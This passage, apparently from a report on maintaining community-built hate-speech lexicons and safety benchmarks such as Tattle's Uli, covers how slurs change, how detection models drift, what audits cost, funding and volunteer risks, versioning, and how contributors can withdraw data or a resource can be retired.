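Words can become slurs without losing their ordinary meanings. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for English examples such as "snowflake", starting from more than 20,000 entries in existing lists of offensive words. They found 19 words with 117 senses between them, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. They dropped very common words and any without a structured dictionary entry, so many more probably exist. Support workers are also likely to meet a new slur well before a dictionary records it. When they add it to a lexicon, they should note its harmless uses so that filters don't hide ordinary posts, such as those about snow.

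It is harder to measure how quickly detection tools go out of date. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from different years. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts, for example, fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on those from 2022. Most of that fall came from hateful posts becoming rarer in the test data, rather than from the model going out of date. The scores of a model that never flagged anything imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about half to under a third. GPT-4o's own scores imply that it found about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from roughly 31% to 36%.

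A second experiment gives better evidence that new words cause problems for language models. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recently coined one, keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its answer for about 9% of the sentences, and another model for 16%.

Large platforms have staff to review their slur lists. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes an annual audit by regional teams, with suggestions from civil-society groups. Before Meta adds a word, its staff collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing it. Applying that standard once to Tattle's 650 entries would mean reading 32,500 posts. At 100 posts an hour and 1,200 rupees an hour, this would take 325 hours and cost about $4,400. A small group could instead review the most severe and ambiguous words every year and the rest less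 often.

Tattle has mostly updated its lexicon in bursts. Volunteers added more than 50 Malayalam words and over 300 annotations during two weeks in late 2023, according to another issue of *Making of Uli* (2023). One person at a partner organisation led most of the Malayalam work, so it could stall if that person left. Short grants also make the project's progress less certain. Tattle's *The Collective Journey Continues* (2024) lists support from GitHub and then Mozilla, and after Uli's launch in 2022 the team spent six months on demonstrations, planning and fundraising.

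According to Tattle's *What is Uli* (2026), Tattle was redesigning Uli's website and community platform in March 2026. It had also held workshops on online abuse with more than 500 people over six months. The workshops are meant to teach, but they could also bring in new words. The benchmark has no comparable activity. Tattle's *Building a Safety Benchmark Dataset in Hindi* lists the project as concluded, although one contributor had wanted people to keep collecting prompts regularly.

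Updates also have to reach people who already have a copy. Tattle's *Meta Hidden Words and Uli* points out that users can import a slur list into Meta's comment filter. If Tattle later removes a word because people have reclaimed it, filters using an old copy will still hide comments that contain it. Each version should therefore have a date and a short list of changes.

### Withdrawal and retirement

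Uli's annotators could stop whenever they wished. To maintain quality, the team discarded the labels of people who left before they had learned the guidelines. The rule didn't cover what would happen if an experienced annotator asked the team to remove her labels.

Removing a person's labels is easy if the file has a code for each annotator, but removing prompts is harder. If a contributor to the Hindi benchmark withdrew a template, staff would need to know which prompts they had made from it, and other people in the group might want to keep those prompts. A project can record the source of each entry under a code and agree in advance how to treat jointly made material.

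Withdrawal becomes less effective after release. The custodian can delete an entry from the next version and ask known users to delete it from their copies, but it can't recall copies that people obtained under an open licence. Contributors need to hear this before they agree to take part, and again shortly before publication, when they can still withdraw completely.

The agreement should also name the people responsible for later changes. The custodian could publish new versions, with a paid reviewer from a partner organisation approving changes in each language. A second organisation could agree to take over if the custodian closes or loses its funding. If nobody has reviewed the data by a set date, the download page should carry a notice that the data is out of date and unsuitable for live filters. Researchers may still need the old version to check earlier results.

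IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, provides an example of how to retire a resource in an orderly way. It announced that it would deprecate one of its shared denylist files on 30 September 2026, named its replacements and asked users to update any automatic downloads.
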